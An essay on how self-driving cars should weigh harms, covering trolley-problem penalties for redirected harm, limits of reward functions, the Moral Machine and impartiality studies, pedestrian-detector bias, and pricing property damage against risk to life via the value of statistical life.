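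Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, describes a driving case where this would matter, from a book by Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair. An empty self-driving car has lost its brakes and is heading for five pedestrians, and the only way to stop it is to send a small self-driving car carrying a passenger into its path. The plan fails if the small car and its passenger are both deleted, but still works if only the passenger is, because the small car is what stops the empty one. The designer therefore also has to decide what to delete. Thomson didn't think the test explained what makes an action wrong anyway, because the loop case fails it too, and an extra stretch of track surely can't matter that much.

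An infinite C is an absolute ban. It works in a trolley case, where the car goes straight however many people are ahead. On a road, harms are only probable, and the ban stops making sense. Suppose going straight would kill each of five people with probability p, while swerving would kill one bystander with probability q. The car compares an expected cost of 5p with one of

$$q(1+C)$$

Suppose going straight would kill five people with probability p, swerving would kill one with probability q, and the objective adds a penalty C if the car kills someone by shifting danger onto them. With C at 9, p at 0.5 and q at 0.1, the expected loss is 2.5 for going straight and 1 for swerving, so the car swerves. If all the deaths were certain, the losses would be 5 and 10, and the car would go straight. If C is infinite, swerving has an infinite expected loss for any q above zero. So does almost everything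 else a car can do, because almost every action shifts some small risk onto somebody. Moving over for a cyclist slightly raises the danger to oncoming traffic, and braking slightly raises it for the driver behind. When almost all actions have the same infinite loss, the objective can't be used to rank them.

Strict priority removes the infinities but is hardly better. A car that ranked redirected harm first would let five people almost certainly die to spare a sixth a one-in-a-billion risk. The rule could instead ban only manoeuvres with more than, say, a 1% chance of redirecting a death. But a car could then make 100 manoeuvres at 0.9% each and have about a 60% chance of killing at least one person without breaking the rule. Foot saw that real outcomes are uncertain and deliberately set this aside to test the doctrine. That was reasonable in philosophy, but a car's designer has to account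 for the uncertainty.

### What counts as doing nothing

"Redirected" means redirected from what would otherwise have happened. On a tramway, the rails determine what would have happened. A self-driving car plans a new trajectory many times a second, and it selects a straight path the same way it selects a swerve. Somebody therefore has to define a default before C can have any effect.

The choice of default looks like a technical detail, but it can decide who dies. Suppose a car with a C of 5 has begun to change lanes when five people step into the new lane and one steps into the old lane. If the default is whatever the car was planning a moment ago, going back redirects harm onto one person. The penalty for that is 6, against 5 for carrying on, so the car kills five. If the default is the lane the car came from, the penalty for going back is only 1, and the car kills one.

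Hölzer argues that cars should brake by default in a crash, without trying to steer around people. This is attractive in practice because an engineer can specify it. The philosophical part of the case is that nobody has found a widely accepted explanation of why redirecting is permissible when the footbridge push isn't, so one option is to stop treating redirection as permissible. This argument relies too heavily on Thomson, who eventually gave up redirection only for the bystander. Shaver reports that Thomson still held in 2008 that a *driver* must turn towards the one. The argument therefore works only if a self-driving car is more like the bystander than the driver.

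When the car is the danger, the trolley driver seems a much closer match. Thomson asks what driving a trolley into five people consists of and answers, "Why, just sitting there, doing nothing!" A University of Colorado teaching handout applies this idea to cars, saying that the car is arguably about to do harm whatever it does. If that's right, C should be zero in these cases because both options are killings, and all the rules in the table favour killing fewer people.

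The bystander becomes relevant when the danger comes from something other than the car. In *The New Trolley Problem*, Woollard discusses an example by the philosopher Geoff Keeling in which a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd. A self-driving car can brake and let the crowd die, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing the rider but saving the crowd. Keeling thinks requiring the car to intervene is too demanding.

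People are sometimes allowed to refuse to help because their bodies are their own, but Woollard points out that an empty car has no such claim. Programming it to intervene is also no more demanding for its programmers than programming it to hold back. So if intervening is permissible at all, which Woollard leaves open, the law could reasonably require it of an empty car even where it couldn't require it of a human driver.

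The people a car might hit are still human, and keep their protection against being harmed. In another of Woollard's cases, a self-driving car is taking a dying passenger to hospital down a narrow road where a pedestrian is trapped. Stopping means that the passenger dies. Woollard thinks the car must stop, even though carrying on could pass for doing nothing. (Kamm imagined a pre-programmed ambulance with a similar choice in 1996, as Nyholm notes.)

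Brian Talbot, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves, whom Woollard discusses, argue that a machine without consciousness isn't an agent and has no duties to break, so the best thing it could do is produce the best outcome. This seems to support a C of zero everywhere, but they don't think it follows that people should build such a machine, because designing one that will kill someone may be as wrong as killing that person directly. Woollard thinks existing moral concepts may not settle when a car's behaviour counts as somebody's doing harm, and that people may have to agree on conventions. If so, engineers can't determine the default by collecting more sensor data.

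### Can any moral view become a score?

Adding C is an example of what philosophers call *consequentialising* a moral view. This means counting a broken rule about actions as a bad feature of the outcome, then ranking the outcomes. Defenders say the method works for any plausible moral view. If they are right, writing ethics as a score doesn't favour one view over another. Critics reply that the ranking only repeats verdicts reached on other grounds, and that the method doesn't work for some views.

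One of Thomson's cases shows how contrived the ranking can become. A surgeon has poisoned five patients, regrets it, and can now save them only by cutting up a healthy visitor for organs. By operating, the surgeon would end up having killed one person instead of five, but Thomson thinks the surgeon must refuse. A ranking that prefers fewer killings gets this wrong, unless it counts only the killings that the surgeon would be committing *now*. In a step-by-step reward, the difference depends on when the penalty is applied. A penalty applied at the poisoning can't affect the later choice, but if it is applied when the patients die, the surgeon can reduce it by operating. A designer faces the same question about a car that caused its own emergency by driving too fast.

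Optional actions are harder to represent with a score. In 1985 Thomson thought that the bystander may throw the switch but doesn't have to. Setting C to exactly 4 makes the options tie, which seems to capture this. But if a sixth person is on the track with the five, throwing the switch scores higher and becomes required. Someone who thinks saving five is optional will probably think the same about saving six, and no single value of C makes both optional.

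Reinforcement learning has a version of this dispute over the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a reward. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) gives an easy proof for one kind of goal, which is to follow a policy that picks a definite action in each state. The reward is +1 for that action and −1 for any other. Any moral code that gives one answer in every situation can therefore be expressed as a reward. But the designer needs to know all the answers before writing the reward, which is what critics of consequentialising complain about.

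Some looser goals cannot be expressed as a reward that depends only on the current step. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that such goals exist for each of three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of trajectories.

One of their examples translates easily into driving. A car will face two emergencies and must endanger either group A or group B in each. Fairness requires each group to bear the danger once, so "A then B" and "B then A" are acceptable, while "A both times" and "B both times" are not. For "A then B" to beat "A both times", the reward at the second step must be higher for endangering B, but for "B then A" to beat "B both times", it must be higher for endangering A. Both can't be true, so if the two fair policies share the top score, the unfair ones must share it too.

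The designer can fix this by adding a record of who bore the danger in the first step to the state, so that the second step's reward can depend on it. Abel and colleagues excluded rewards based on whole histories partly because the number of possible histories grows so quickly that learning from them becomes impractical. Recording one fact adds much less to learn, provided that the designer knows which fact matters.

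These failures also occur outside specially built examples. When Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies in tiny environments, typically with four states and three actions, they nearly always found some sets that no reward could express. They also found an algorithm that checks whether a suitable reward exists and, if so, produces it. But they proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both, which is a more awkward result for a company expanding from city to city.

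Fair lotteries cause a similar problem. If a car must hit one of two people, a designer might want it to choose at random, with equal chances for each. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (2024) shows that no reward of this kind can make a random choice the only best policy. Such a reward can make the two options tie, but then always hitting the person on the left scores just as well. The designer could get round this by generating a random number, including it in the state and rewarding the car for following it.

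Memory and random numbers don't help with an absolute ban. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward can't express goals that treat outcomes as incomparable or incommensurable. Two outcomes are incomparable if neither is better and they aren't equally good. An infinite C makes outcomes incommensurable, because no number of lives saved makes up for one redirected death. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) neither affirms nor refutes the hypothesis, but sets out the conditions that goals must meet for it to hold. People may see this limit on rewards as a fault in rewards or in the ban, depending on whether they believe in absolute bans. Either way, a designer who wants an absolute ban has to enforce it outside the reward, as a hard constraint or a strict priority, and then decide how small a risk the car may ignore.

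## Should it matter who is in the road?

The scores in the trolley cases counted every death the same, whoever died. An objective doesn't have to do this. It could set a larger penalty for hitting a child than an adult, or a smaller one for hitting somebody who crossed on a red signal. Discussions of "identity" tend to run together four differences that need separate arguments:

- personal traits, such as age, sex and social status
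- type of road user, such as pedestrian, cyclist or car occupant
- conduct, such as crossing legally or illegally
- the number of people in danger

Unlike age, waiting for the signal is a choice, and a pedestrian can become a car occupant by getting into a taxi.

### What the Moral Machine measured

The largest collection of opinions on these differences comes from an online game that researchers at the MIT Media Lab launched in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions by players from 233 countries and territories. The game went viral, so the players were self-selected. Each dilemma showed a self-driving car with failed brakes and two groups of one to five characters, and the player chose which group should die. Players could not spare both groups or leave the choice to chance.

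A session had 13 dilemmas. Twelve tested species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status, with two for each. The software varied three other things at random: whether the car would have to swerve, whether the characters were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. The thirteenth was completely random.

| Difference | Players tended to spare | Strength of preference |
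|---|---|---|
| Personal traits | Younger over older | Strong |
| Personal traits | Women over men, fit over large, executives over homeless people | Weaker but clear |
| Type of road user | Pedestrians over passengers | Weak |
| Conduct | Legal over illegal crossing | Moderate |
| Number | More over fewer | Strong |
| Species | Humans over pets | Strong |
| Car's action | Staying on course over swerving | Weak |

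Awad and colleagues measured each effect by subtracting the proportion of times players spared characters with one feature from the proportion for the opposite feature. The software set the other features at random, so their effects should largely average out. For age, the difference was 0.49 in favour of the young. Since one of the two groups died in every scenario, players spared the younger group about 75% of the time and the older group about 25%. For staying on course, the difference was 0.06, so players chose to stay on course about 53% of the time and to swerve about 47%.

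These figures depend on the mix of dilemmas, although they look like weights for an objective function. The game almost always set young against old and men against women. Awad and colleagues estimate in their supplement that giving equal space to dilemmas between similar groups would halve the effects of age, sex, fitness, status and species, and leave the effect of number unchanged. The dilemmas about number set a group against a matching group with extra characters, so their results can't show how many older people players would sacrifice for one child.

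About 70% of the players were male, and most were university-educated and in their twenties or thirties. Reweighting the American answers to match the census changed little, apart from the preference for pedestrians. But this couldn't correct for any difference between people who play such games and people of the same age, sex, income and education who don't.

Awad and colleagues also grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 players by how similar their preferences were. This produced three clusters:

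- a Western cluster, with North America and much of Europe
- an Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia
- a Southern cluster, with Latin America, France and some territories with French ties

Preferences for sparing the young and people of higher status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. Southern players also had a stronger preference for sparing women and fit people, and a weaker one for sparing humans over pets. Preferences for sparing pedestrians and people crossing legally were about the same in all three clusters. A single worldwide weight for age would therefore suit some countries much better than others, even if most players in every country preferred to spare the young.

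### Offering equal treatment

A player who thought the car should ignore sex could not say so. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested whether this mattered by asking 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how to program such cars. Half had to choose between two groups, and 87.7% of them preferred to save women over men. The others could also choose to treat both groups equally, and 97.9% of them chose to treat men and women equally. Equal treatment was the most popular answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer, which was one of eight.

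The wording made equal treatment sound painless, so a second study described the third option as deciding whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. For gender, 92.6% of respondents still chose it, as did 88.8% for fitness and 84.7% for status. But 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. Bigman and Gray also asked what would have happened if the game had made players choose between black and white people. The answers might have revealed racial bias, but this wouldn't mean the players wanted racist cars.

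In a published reply, Awad and colleagues accepted that their players couldn't state a preference for equality, but pointed out that players could have ignored age, and that its effect would have vanished if millions had done so. They also objected to the wording of the first study, in which two options mentioned killing and the third did not. An equally accurate third option would be a car that will "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". The second study had already used more neutral wording, and support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions.

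The reply also included new data from 585,531 players, who had used sliders after the dilemmas to state how much each factor should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Equal treatment was the most common answer for sex, fitness and status, but not for age, legal crossing or number. On status, the players contradicted their own earlier choices, which had favoured executives over homeless people. These answers are better evidence than the dilemmas alone, but each slider started at an estimate based on the player's earlier choices, and that starting point may have influenced the answer.

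Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that a car cannot follow the instruction "treat them equally" because it specifies what to ignore but not whom to hit. They therefore offered 102 people an impartial option with a definite rule: stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim from one accident to the next. Staying on course was the most popular, chosen 76.1% of the time, compared with 67.0% for random choice and 61.1% for alternation.

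Even the popular rule of impartiality can give terrible results. In one example, a car is about to hit a mother and child, and can swerve to spare either of them but not both. Staying on course is impartial but kills both. The car needs a rule that considers the number of deaths to make it swerve, and another rule, such as choosing at random, to decide which way.

Across the studies, support for the impartial option was fairly stable on gender but not on age. It received 97.9%, 92.6% and 89.5% of answers on gender in the three versions, but 77.3%, 61.1% and 41.2% on age, so in the latest version most people preferred to save the young. The samples and questions differed, and 102 people is a small number, but whether a designer can cite public opinion for or against an age term depends on which questionnaire they use.

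Other experiments have repeated the original pattern. *How does the method change what we measure?* compares virtual reality with written surveys, and reports that the number of human victims mattered most, followed by age and then gender. Repeating a forced choice shows that the answers are reliable, but it doesn't address the objection that people would rather not choose on those grounds.

This matters when researchers use the answers as a standard for machines. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, compared 75 configurations of language models with the average Moral Machine player and found that a tenfold increase in model size cut the distance between them by about 21%. Because the measure covers all nine factors, including status, a model that ignored status would score better if it began to favour people of higher status, although the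 players rejected that preference when they used the sliders. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects more generally that such a benchmark can measure only how people label a dilemma on average, not whether they are right.

### Age, sex and status

The main argument for ignoring personal traits is that every life has equal worth. Few people defend including a term for sex or status in the objective function. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, which tested Moral Machine answers against several ethical theories, left out status, gender and fitness because none of those theories distinguishes between people by these traits. Popularity wouldn't be a good defence of such a term either, since *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) notes that preferences may reflect prejudice. Awad and colleagues found some support for this worry, as players from countries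 with more economic inequality showed a stronger preference for sparing people of higher status.

There is a better case for considering age than sex or status. A child who dies loses more years of life than an older person does, so a designer who wants to save as much life as possible might count years instead of people. But then one child with 70 years left would outweigh four people with 15 years each, and the car would kill the four. Counting years would also give weight to sex and status, because women tend to live longer than men and rich people longer than poor people.

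A different argument for favouring the young does not depend on this arithmetic. Everyone starts out young, so a rule that protects young people could benefit each person at some point in life, whereas a rule that protects women never benefits most men. This makes age less like sex or race than it seems. However, people who are already old when the rule is introduced would be disadvantaged by it without ever having benefited.

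Setting a rule for every car is also different from making a single driver's decision. *Why the moral machine is a monster* (2019) criticises the idea that designers can work out what one driver should do and then apply it to all vehicles. A driver who swerves towards an older person makes one choice in a panic, but a company that adds an age term to the objective function exposes older people to extra danger from its whole fleet, and they would have good reason to resent it.

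A car can ignore age when valuing lives and still use it to predict behaviour. Children are more likely than adults to run into the road, so a car should slow down near them. That delays the passengers by a few seconds and doesn't treat anyone else's life as worth less. Bigman and Gray suggest that cars could treat people equally by ignoring traits or not detecting them, but a car that couldn't recognise children would have less warning that someone might run out.

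### Road users and helmets

The best reason to distinguish between types of road user is physical. A pedestrian hit at 50 km/h is much more likely to die than someone inside a modern car hit at the same speed. An objective that counts expected harm will therefore protect pedestrians more, even if it values everyone's life equally. If it then adds a larger penalty for hitting a pedestrian, the designer should check that the penalty isn't counting the same fragility twice. (There may be other reasons for separate penalties, such as who brought the danger to the road.)

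Fragility also complicates the argument about age, because older people are more likely than young adults to die in the same collision. A car that minimises expected deaths therefore tends to protect older people, while one that minimises lost years of life tends to protect the young.

A drawback of minimising expected harm is that it can shift danger onto people who take precautions. In a well-known example, a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. If the rider without a helmet has a 60% chance of dying when hit and the other has a 40% chance, a car that minimises expected deaths will always hit the rider with the helmet. Riders who know about this rule have a reason to leave their helmets at home.

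That reason is probably weak. Let *a* be a rider's chance of an ordinary crash in a year, and *b* the chance of being in one of these dilemmas with a rider who made the opposite choice about helmets. If both are small, the chance of dying in the year is roughly

$$0.4a+0.4b\ \text{ with a helmet},\qquad 0.6a\ \text{ without one}$$

Wearing a helmet is safer as long as the dilemmas (*b*) are less than half as common as ordinary crashes (*a*).

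The unfairness doesn't depend on how common the dilemmas are. A designer could avoid it by ignoring helmets and choosing at random, which would raise the expected number of deaths in each dilemma from 0.4 to 0.5. Whether the extra deaths are justified depends on how much fairness to careful people matters compared with saving lives.

The incentive could be stronger in ordinary driving. If the penalty for passing close to a rider depends on how badly that rider would be hurt, the car may leave a smaller gap beside someone wearing a helmet. Cars pass riders all the time, so even a small difference could add up. A designer could prevent this by setting the gap for motorcyclists as a group, regardless of their protective equipment.

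### Conduct and numbers

People who support a term for pedestrians' conduct usually appeal to fault. If someone has to be hit, it seems unfair to hit a person who waited for the signal rather than one who ignored it. Paulo and colleagues suggest that people may drop impartiality here because a jaywalker can be partly responsible for the dilemma.

This is more convincing when the jaywalker causes the emergency by stepping in front of a working car. In the Moral Machine, the emergency starts when the car's brakes fail, and crossing illegally puts a person in the way but doesn't cause that failure. The usual penalty for jaywalking is also a small fine, so even a guilty pedestrian could reasonably object to a car designed to hit them rather than someone else.

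Conduct is also hard to interpret. A person in the road on a red signal may have started on green and walked slowly, or may be a child who doesn't understand the signal. Awad and colleagues found that players from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of illegal crossing, and suggested that these players were used to people breaking rules. A car could still use conduct to predict how a person will move, since someone who has ignored one signal may ignore the next.

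Number has the widest support of the four. *Humans, machines, and double standards?* reports that participants thought actions that spared the most lives were easier to justify, whether a person or a car was driving. The idea that all lives have equal worth seems to support this, because if each life counts the same, two lives count twice as much as one. Opponents reply that each person can lose only one life, and that tossing a coin would give everyone the same chance of survival. Germany's ethics commission, which ruled out distinctions based on personal features in 2017, took no clear position on numbers.

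A term for the number of people at risk also has a practical problem. A car can usually count the people on a crossing, but it can't see how many are in a van with dark windows. If it counts only the people it can see, it gives hidden passengers no weight. If it assumes an average number, it will sometimes put a full minibus at risk to spare two pedestrians.

### What the car can tell

In the Moral Machine, each character was known with complete certainty to be a child or an adult, an executive or a homeless person. Awad and colleagues call this certainty technologically unrealistic. A typical pedestrian detector draws boxes on a camera image and gives each one a confidence score for how likely it is to contain a person. The engineer sets a threshold, and the system discards boxes that score below it. A low threshold misses fewer people but produces more false alarms, which can make a car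 brake for nothing.

Detectors vary widely in how many pedestrians they miss. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors on images from 31 European cities with 194,909 labelled pedestrians, many partly hidden. The best, Cascade R-CNN, missed 1.2% with no threshold and 10.8% with a threshold of 0.75. ALFNet missed 7.2% and 60.6%. These are research programs working from single images. A real car should miss far fewer people, because it tracks them over many frames and may also have radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. But radar and lidar are much better at detecting a person than at estimating their age.

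Even people can't always read traits from images, and social status has no reliable visible sign. In *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023), two annotators labelled pedestrians as male or female and as children or adults, using only reasonably large figures with little or nothing hidden. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, they scored between 0.80 and 0.87 for gender and between 0.83 and 0.93 for age. Those scores are good, but the annotators had time to look and did not try to identify elderly people.

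These errors affect any term for a trait, and they matter most when the trait is uncommon. Suppose 10% of pedestrians in an area are children, and a classifier recognises 90% of the children but also mistakes 10% of the adults for children. Out of 1,000 pedestrians, it correctly labels 90 children and wrongly labels 90 adults as children. Half the people who get the extra protection are adults, while ten children get none. If the weight on age is large enough, such mistakes could make the car swerve towards a child it failed to recognise to spare an adult it labelled as a child.

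The type of road user is much easier to detect, because driving systems already need to tell a cyclist from a van to predict how each will move. Conduct falls in between, since a car may be able to detect the signal and the person but not the person's reason for crossing.

### Equal penalties, unequal danger

Leaving traits out of the reward avoids classification errors, but doesn't make everyone equally safe. Li and colleagues ran eight detectors on four sets of street images. The proportions of children and adults that the detectors missed differed by 20.14% on average. The difference was only 1.19% for gender and 0.44% for skin tone, although the detectors missed noticeably more women than men at night.

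The result for children agrees with *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019), which also found that detectors performed clearly worse on them. The evidence on skin tone is less consistent. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes studies in which older detectors did worse on darker-skinned people. Li and colleagues could test skin tone on only one of their four datasets because the European images contained so few people with dark skin.

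If a detector is less confident about some people than others, the difference can act like a weight in the objective. Suppose the penalty for hitting anyone is 100 points, and the planner multiplies it by the detector's confidence that a person is there. If the confidence is 0.9 for an adult and 0.6 for a child, the expected penalties for driving into them are 90 and 60. The car will behave as though the child's life were worth two-thirds of the adult's, even though the objective has no term for age. If the confidence falls below the detection threshold, the planner gives the child no weight.

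Late detection can do the same damage. At 50 km/h, a car that notices somebody half a second later travels another 7 metres before it starts to brake. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that detectors did worse on people seen from the side, who are typically crossing the road. A detector with a low average miss rate can therefore still be weak in the situations where a miss is most dangerous.

People's traits can also affect the decisions of a system that learns from data. Xu, Sengar and colleagues (2025), in *Where is morality on wheels?*, gave language models 13,122 dilemmas in which a car had to endanger either its passengers or pedestrians. Age, gender and the expected number of deaths all significantly affected GPT-4's choices, though nobody had told it how to weigh them. The dilemmas described each group's age and gender in words, so a driving system that receives only positions and speeds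 would have less opportunity to pick up such preferences, while one that learns from camera images and human driving might have more.

The same manoeuvre can be more dangerous for some people than for others. If a car leaves just enough time for an average walker to finish crossing, a slow walker may still be in the road when it arrives. Ignoring age in the reward wouldn't prevent this, because the planner would still have to predict each person's speed and wait for the slower ones.

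A company that wants its cars to ignore people's traits on the road still needs to record those traits in its tests, to check whether the cars miss some groups more often or brake later for them. Better detection may reduce these gaps without a separate term for fairness. In Khoshkdahan and colleagues' tests, Cascade R-CNN had both the lowest miss rate and the smallest differences between groups. Li and colleagues found that detectors could be fairer and more accurate in brighter conditions.

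## How should property damage be weighed against danger to people?

If a car can avoid killing a pedestrian only by denting a parked van, it should dent the van. Almost nobody disputes this, because the death would otherwise be certain. Suppose instead that a pedestrian is hesitating at the kerb. If the car stays in its lane, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the pedestrian will step out and die. If it swerves into a row of empty parked cars, it will certainly do $20,000 of damage but hurt nobody. People accept small risks to life for much less than $20,000 whenever they drive to a shop, so the principle that life matters more than property doesn't settle this case.

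*Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (2026) describes a method for estimating danger that is fast enough for a car to use while planning. It combines the probability of a collision with its severity, and gives different severities to different kinds of collision. The designer still has to decide how much property damage to accept for a given reduction in danger to people.

### The value of a statistical life

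Governments make the same comparison when they decide whether to pay for a safer junction. Many use the *value of statistical life*, the sum they treat as worth spending to prevent one expected death across many small risks. In an example from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2021), 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to cut their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and one fewer of them would be expected to die, so the value of statistical life is $10 million. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) describes this as a valuation of reductions in risk, "not the valuation of life as such".

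In the 1960s and 1970s, analysts used the victim's expected earnings instead, which left out most of the reasons people want to stay alive. Economists now try to find out what people would pay for safety. They can ask people directly, but the amounts people give often don't rise in proportion to the risk. They can also study purchases, but people choose a bicycle helmet partly for its style and comfort. The department relies on how much extra employers must pay workers to take more dangerous jobs. It found 15 studies that looked suitable, rejected six (two for implausibly high estimates of $22 million and $36 million) and averaged the other nine to get $9.1 million in 2012.

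The department has since adjusted the figure for prices and incomes. It was $11.6 million for 2020. The current figure is $14.2 million, from the March 2026 update to *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021).

### The swerve in dollars

Knox and colleagues suggest building a driving objective on this figure. The score would be the expected change in net profit, summed over everyone the trip affects, with injuries, delays and repairs all converted into money. Since every term would be in the same unit, the designer wouldn't need to invent weights. Knox and colleagues knew of nobody who had used such an objective for driving, but regulators already price crashes this way. *Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025), from the US truck and bus safety regulator, adds medical bills, lost productivity and legal costs to a share of the value of statistical life.

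If V is the value of statistical life, D the damage from swerving and p the chance that staying in lane kills the pedestrian, the car swerves when

$$pV>D,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad p>D/V$$

With the 2020 figure, staying has an expected loss of $11,600. That is less than $20,000, so the car stays. It would swerve only if the chance of a death were above about 1 in 580. With the current figure, the expected loss is $14,200. The car still stays, but it would swerve if the chance were above about 1 in 710.

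The figure is uncertain. When it was $9.6 million, the department told analysts to also test their conclusions with $5.4 million and $13.4 million. The same proportions today would give a range of roughly $8 million to $19.8 million. Even at the top of that range, the car stays, but the margin is less than $200.

Counting injuries can reverse the answer. The department values avoiding a serious injury at 10.5% of the value of avoiding a death, or about $1.5 million at current rates. If staying also carries a 1 in 100 chance of a serious injury, the expected loss from staying rises by $14,900, to about $29,100, so the car swerves.

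A money-based objective can strongly protect people when doing so costs little. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) cites official American figures of $9.4 million for a death and $13.30 for an hour of a person's travel time. At those rates, making one passenger wait 17 seconds behind a cyclist costs about 6 cents, so the wait is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of a death by more than 1 in 150 million.

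The method looks much worse when death is close to certain. If the car could spare a pedestrian only by destroying a lorry carrying $15 million of electronics, the method would have it kill the pedestrian. Goodall argues that this misuses the figure, which is meant for setting priorities among safety improvements. People don't consult it before rescuing trapped miners, and paying $9.4 million doesn't entitle anyone to kill someone. The US Department of Transportation also warns that a constant value stops being appropriate when the sum is a substantial part of a person's annual income. For most people $14,200 is already that much, so even the 1 in 1,000 example may be outside the range where the figure applies.

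Goodall's remedy is to make the value of a life rise steeply as death becomes more likely. This would put the pedestrian's life ahead of the lorry owner's property, but it can also increase the number of deaths. Suppose one certain death counts ten times as much as the same expected loss of life spread over many people as small risks. To prevent one certain death, the car would then impose a 1 in 1,000 risk on almost 10,000 other people, about ten of whom would die.

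The difference between a small risk and a certain death also shrinks when one company controls many cars. If its fleet faces the case of the pedestrian at the kerb 1,000 times and always stays in lane, it avoids $20 million of damage and kills one person on average. The company can predict this when it writes the rule, though nobody can predict which pedestrian will die.

### Ranking life first

If a car gives life strict priority, it considers property damage only when its options have equal expected deaths, so its designers don't have to put a price on life. Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, represents such a ranking with a separate number for each concern. Suppose staying on course would result in 0.001 expected deaths and no damage, while swerving would result in no deaths and $20,000 of damage. The car would swerve, which fits the widespread view, shared by Germany's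 ethics commission, that human life ranks above property. But the car would also cause $20 million of damage to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of a death.

Taken literally, the rule also forbids most driving. In one of Smith's examples, a person could drive to the pharmacy to get painkillers for a friend's headache. The drive might kill someone, and even a tiny chance of a death outranks the headache, so a self-driving car following this rule would not make the trip. It could set off only if staying parked were at least as dangerous, for instance because the passenger would otherwise drive home drunk. Once moving, it would travel at whatever speed was least likely to kill anyone, however long the trip took.

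A planner can avoid this result by scoring only the most likely outcome of each trajectory. The rulebooks that Censi and colleagues describe can include a rule that measures harm as the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. In the most likely outcome, that energy is usually zero for every trajectory, so the planner chooses by lower-ranked rules such as path length. But this planner would also ignore the 1 in 1,000 chance that the pedestrian steps out.

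Including probabilities makes it important to measure harm well. Goodall considers a car that gives first priority to avoiding pedestrians and cyclists, then other vehicles, then objects. If its rule counts only the probability of a collision, the car might accelerate to keep a 1% chance of missing another vehicle, even though braking would lead to a certain but minor bump. If the rule counted expected energy, as Censi and colleagues' measure would allow, the car would brake.

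### How small a danger can a car ignore?

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers two alternatives to counting every risk. The rule could count only harms that are certain, but then it would almost never apply. Or it could let other considerations outweigh any risk below a threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 1 in 1,000 and the car treats any smaller risk as zero. It would not scratch a $200 bumper to remove a 1 in 1,001 chance of killing someone, although removing that risk is worth about $14,200 by the official American figure. If the chance were 1 in 999, it would destroy any amount of property to remove it. Using the money-based objective below the threshold would make the car count the smaller risk, but its behaviour would still change suddenly at the threshold.

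As with redirected harm, risks that are each below the threshold can add up to one above it, which is Huemer's main objection. Whether a manoeuvre is acceptable can then depend on how far ahead the car plans. If the car will pass two pedestrians, each with a 0.0006 chance of being killed, a planner that looks three seconds ahead may count two acceptable risks, while one that looks ten seconds ahead counts a single unacceptable one.

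Smith raises a similar problem about how to divide up outcomes. Suppose a huge pile of painkillers contains ten poisoned pills. If each poisoned pill counts as a separate outcome, the chance of picking any particular one may be small enough to ignore, even though the chance of picking one of the ten is not. Similarly, a program that assesses the risk to each of ten pedestrians separately could ignore a danger that it would act on if it assessed the risk to the group.

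Chad Lee-Stronach's *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) defends strict priority and, by Smith's account, tries to repair it by leaving sufficiently improbable outcomes out of the decision. Smith would instead ignore sufficiently abnormal outcomes, a test that doesn't depend on how finely someone divides the outcomes. But driving systems calculate probabilities, so engineers would need a separate way to measure abnormality. They could also limit the total risk a car creates over a year. That would stop small risks from adding up unnoticed, but a car that reached its limit early would have to stay parked for the rest of the year.

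### What published weights imply

Many designers have weighted harm to people against property damage without any of this argument. In *CIRL*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated car with a penalty of 100 for hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian and 50 for hitting anything else, such as a tree or a pole. Hitting an empty car or two poles therefore counted as much as hitting a person. If 100 points stood for $14.2 million, the penalty for hitting one pole would be $7.1 million.

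The rest of the reward made the losses from hitting a pole and hitting a pedestrian even closer in relative terms. The car earned up to 25 points per step for its speed when following a lane, and a collision ended the trip. Each later step counted 10% less than the one before, so a car earning the full 25 points lost about 225 points of future reward if it crashed. The total loss was about 275 points for a pole and 325 for a pedestrian. A car that maximised this reward would accept up to an 85% chance of hitting the pedestrian to avoid a certain collision with the pole.

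Liang and colleagues first trained the car to imitate human driving, so it may never have behaved like this. They were also trying to do well on a simulator benchmark, not to put a value on human life. But other systems have used similar weights. Knox and colleagues report that LeTS-Drive penalised hitting a pedestrian the same as hitting a stationary obstacle at the same speed, and that a 2020 system deducted 50 points for either a crash or running out of time.

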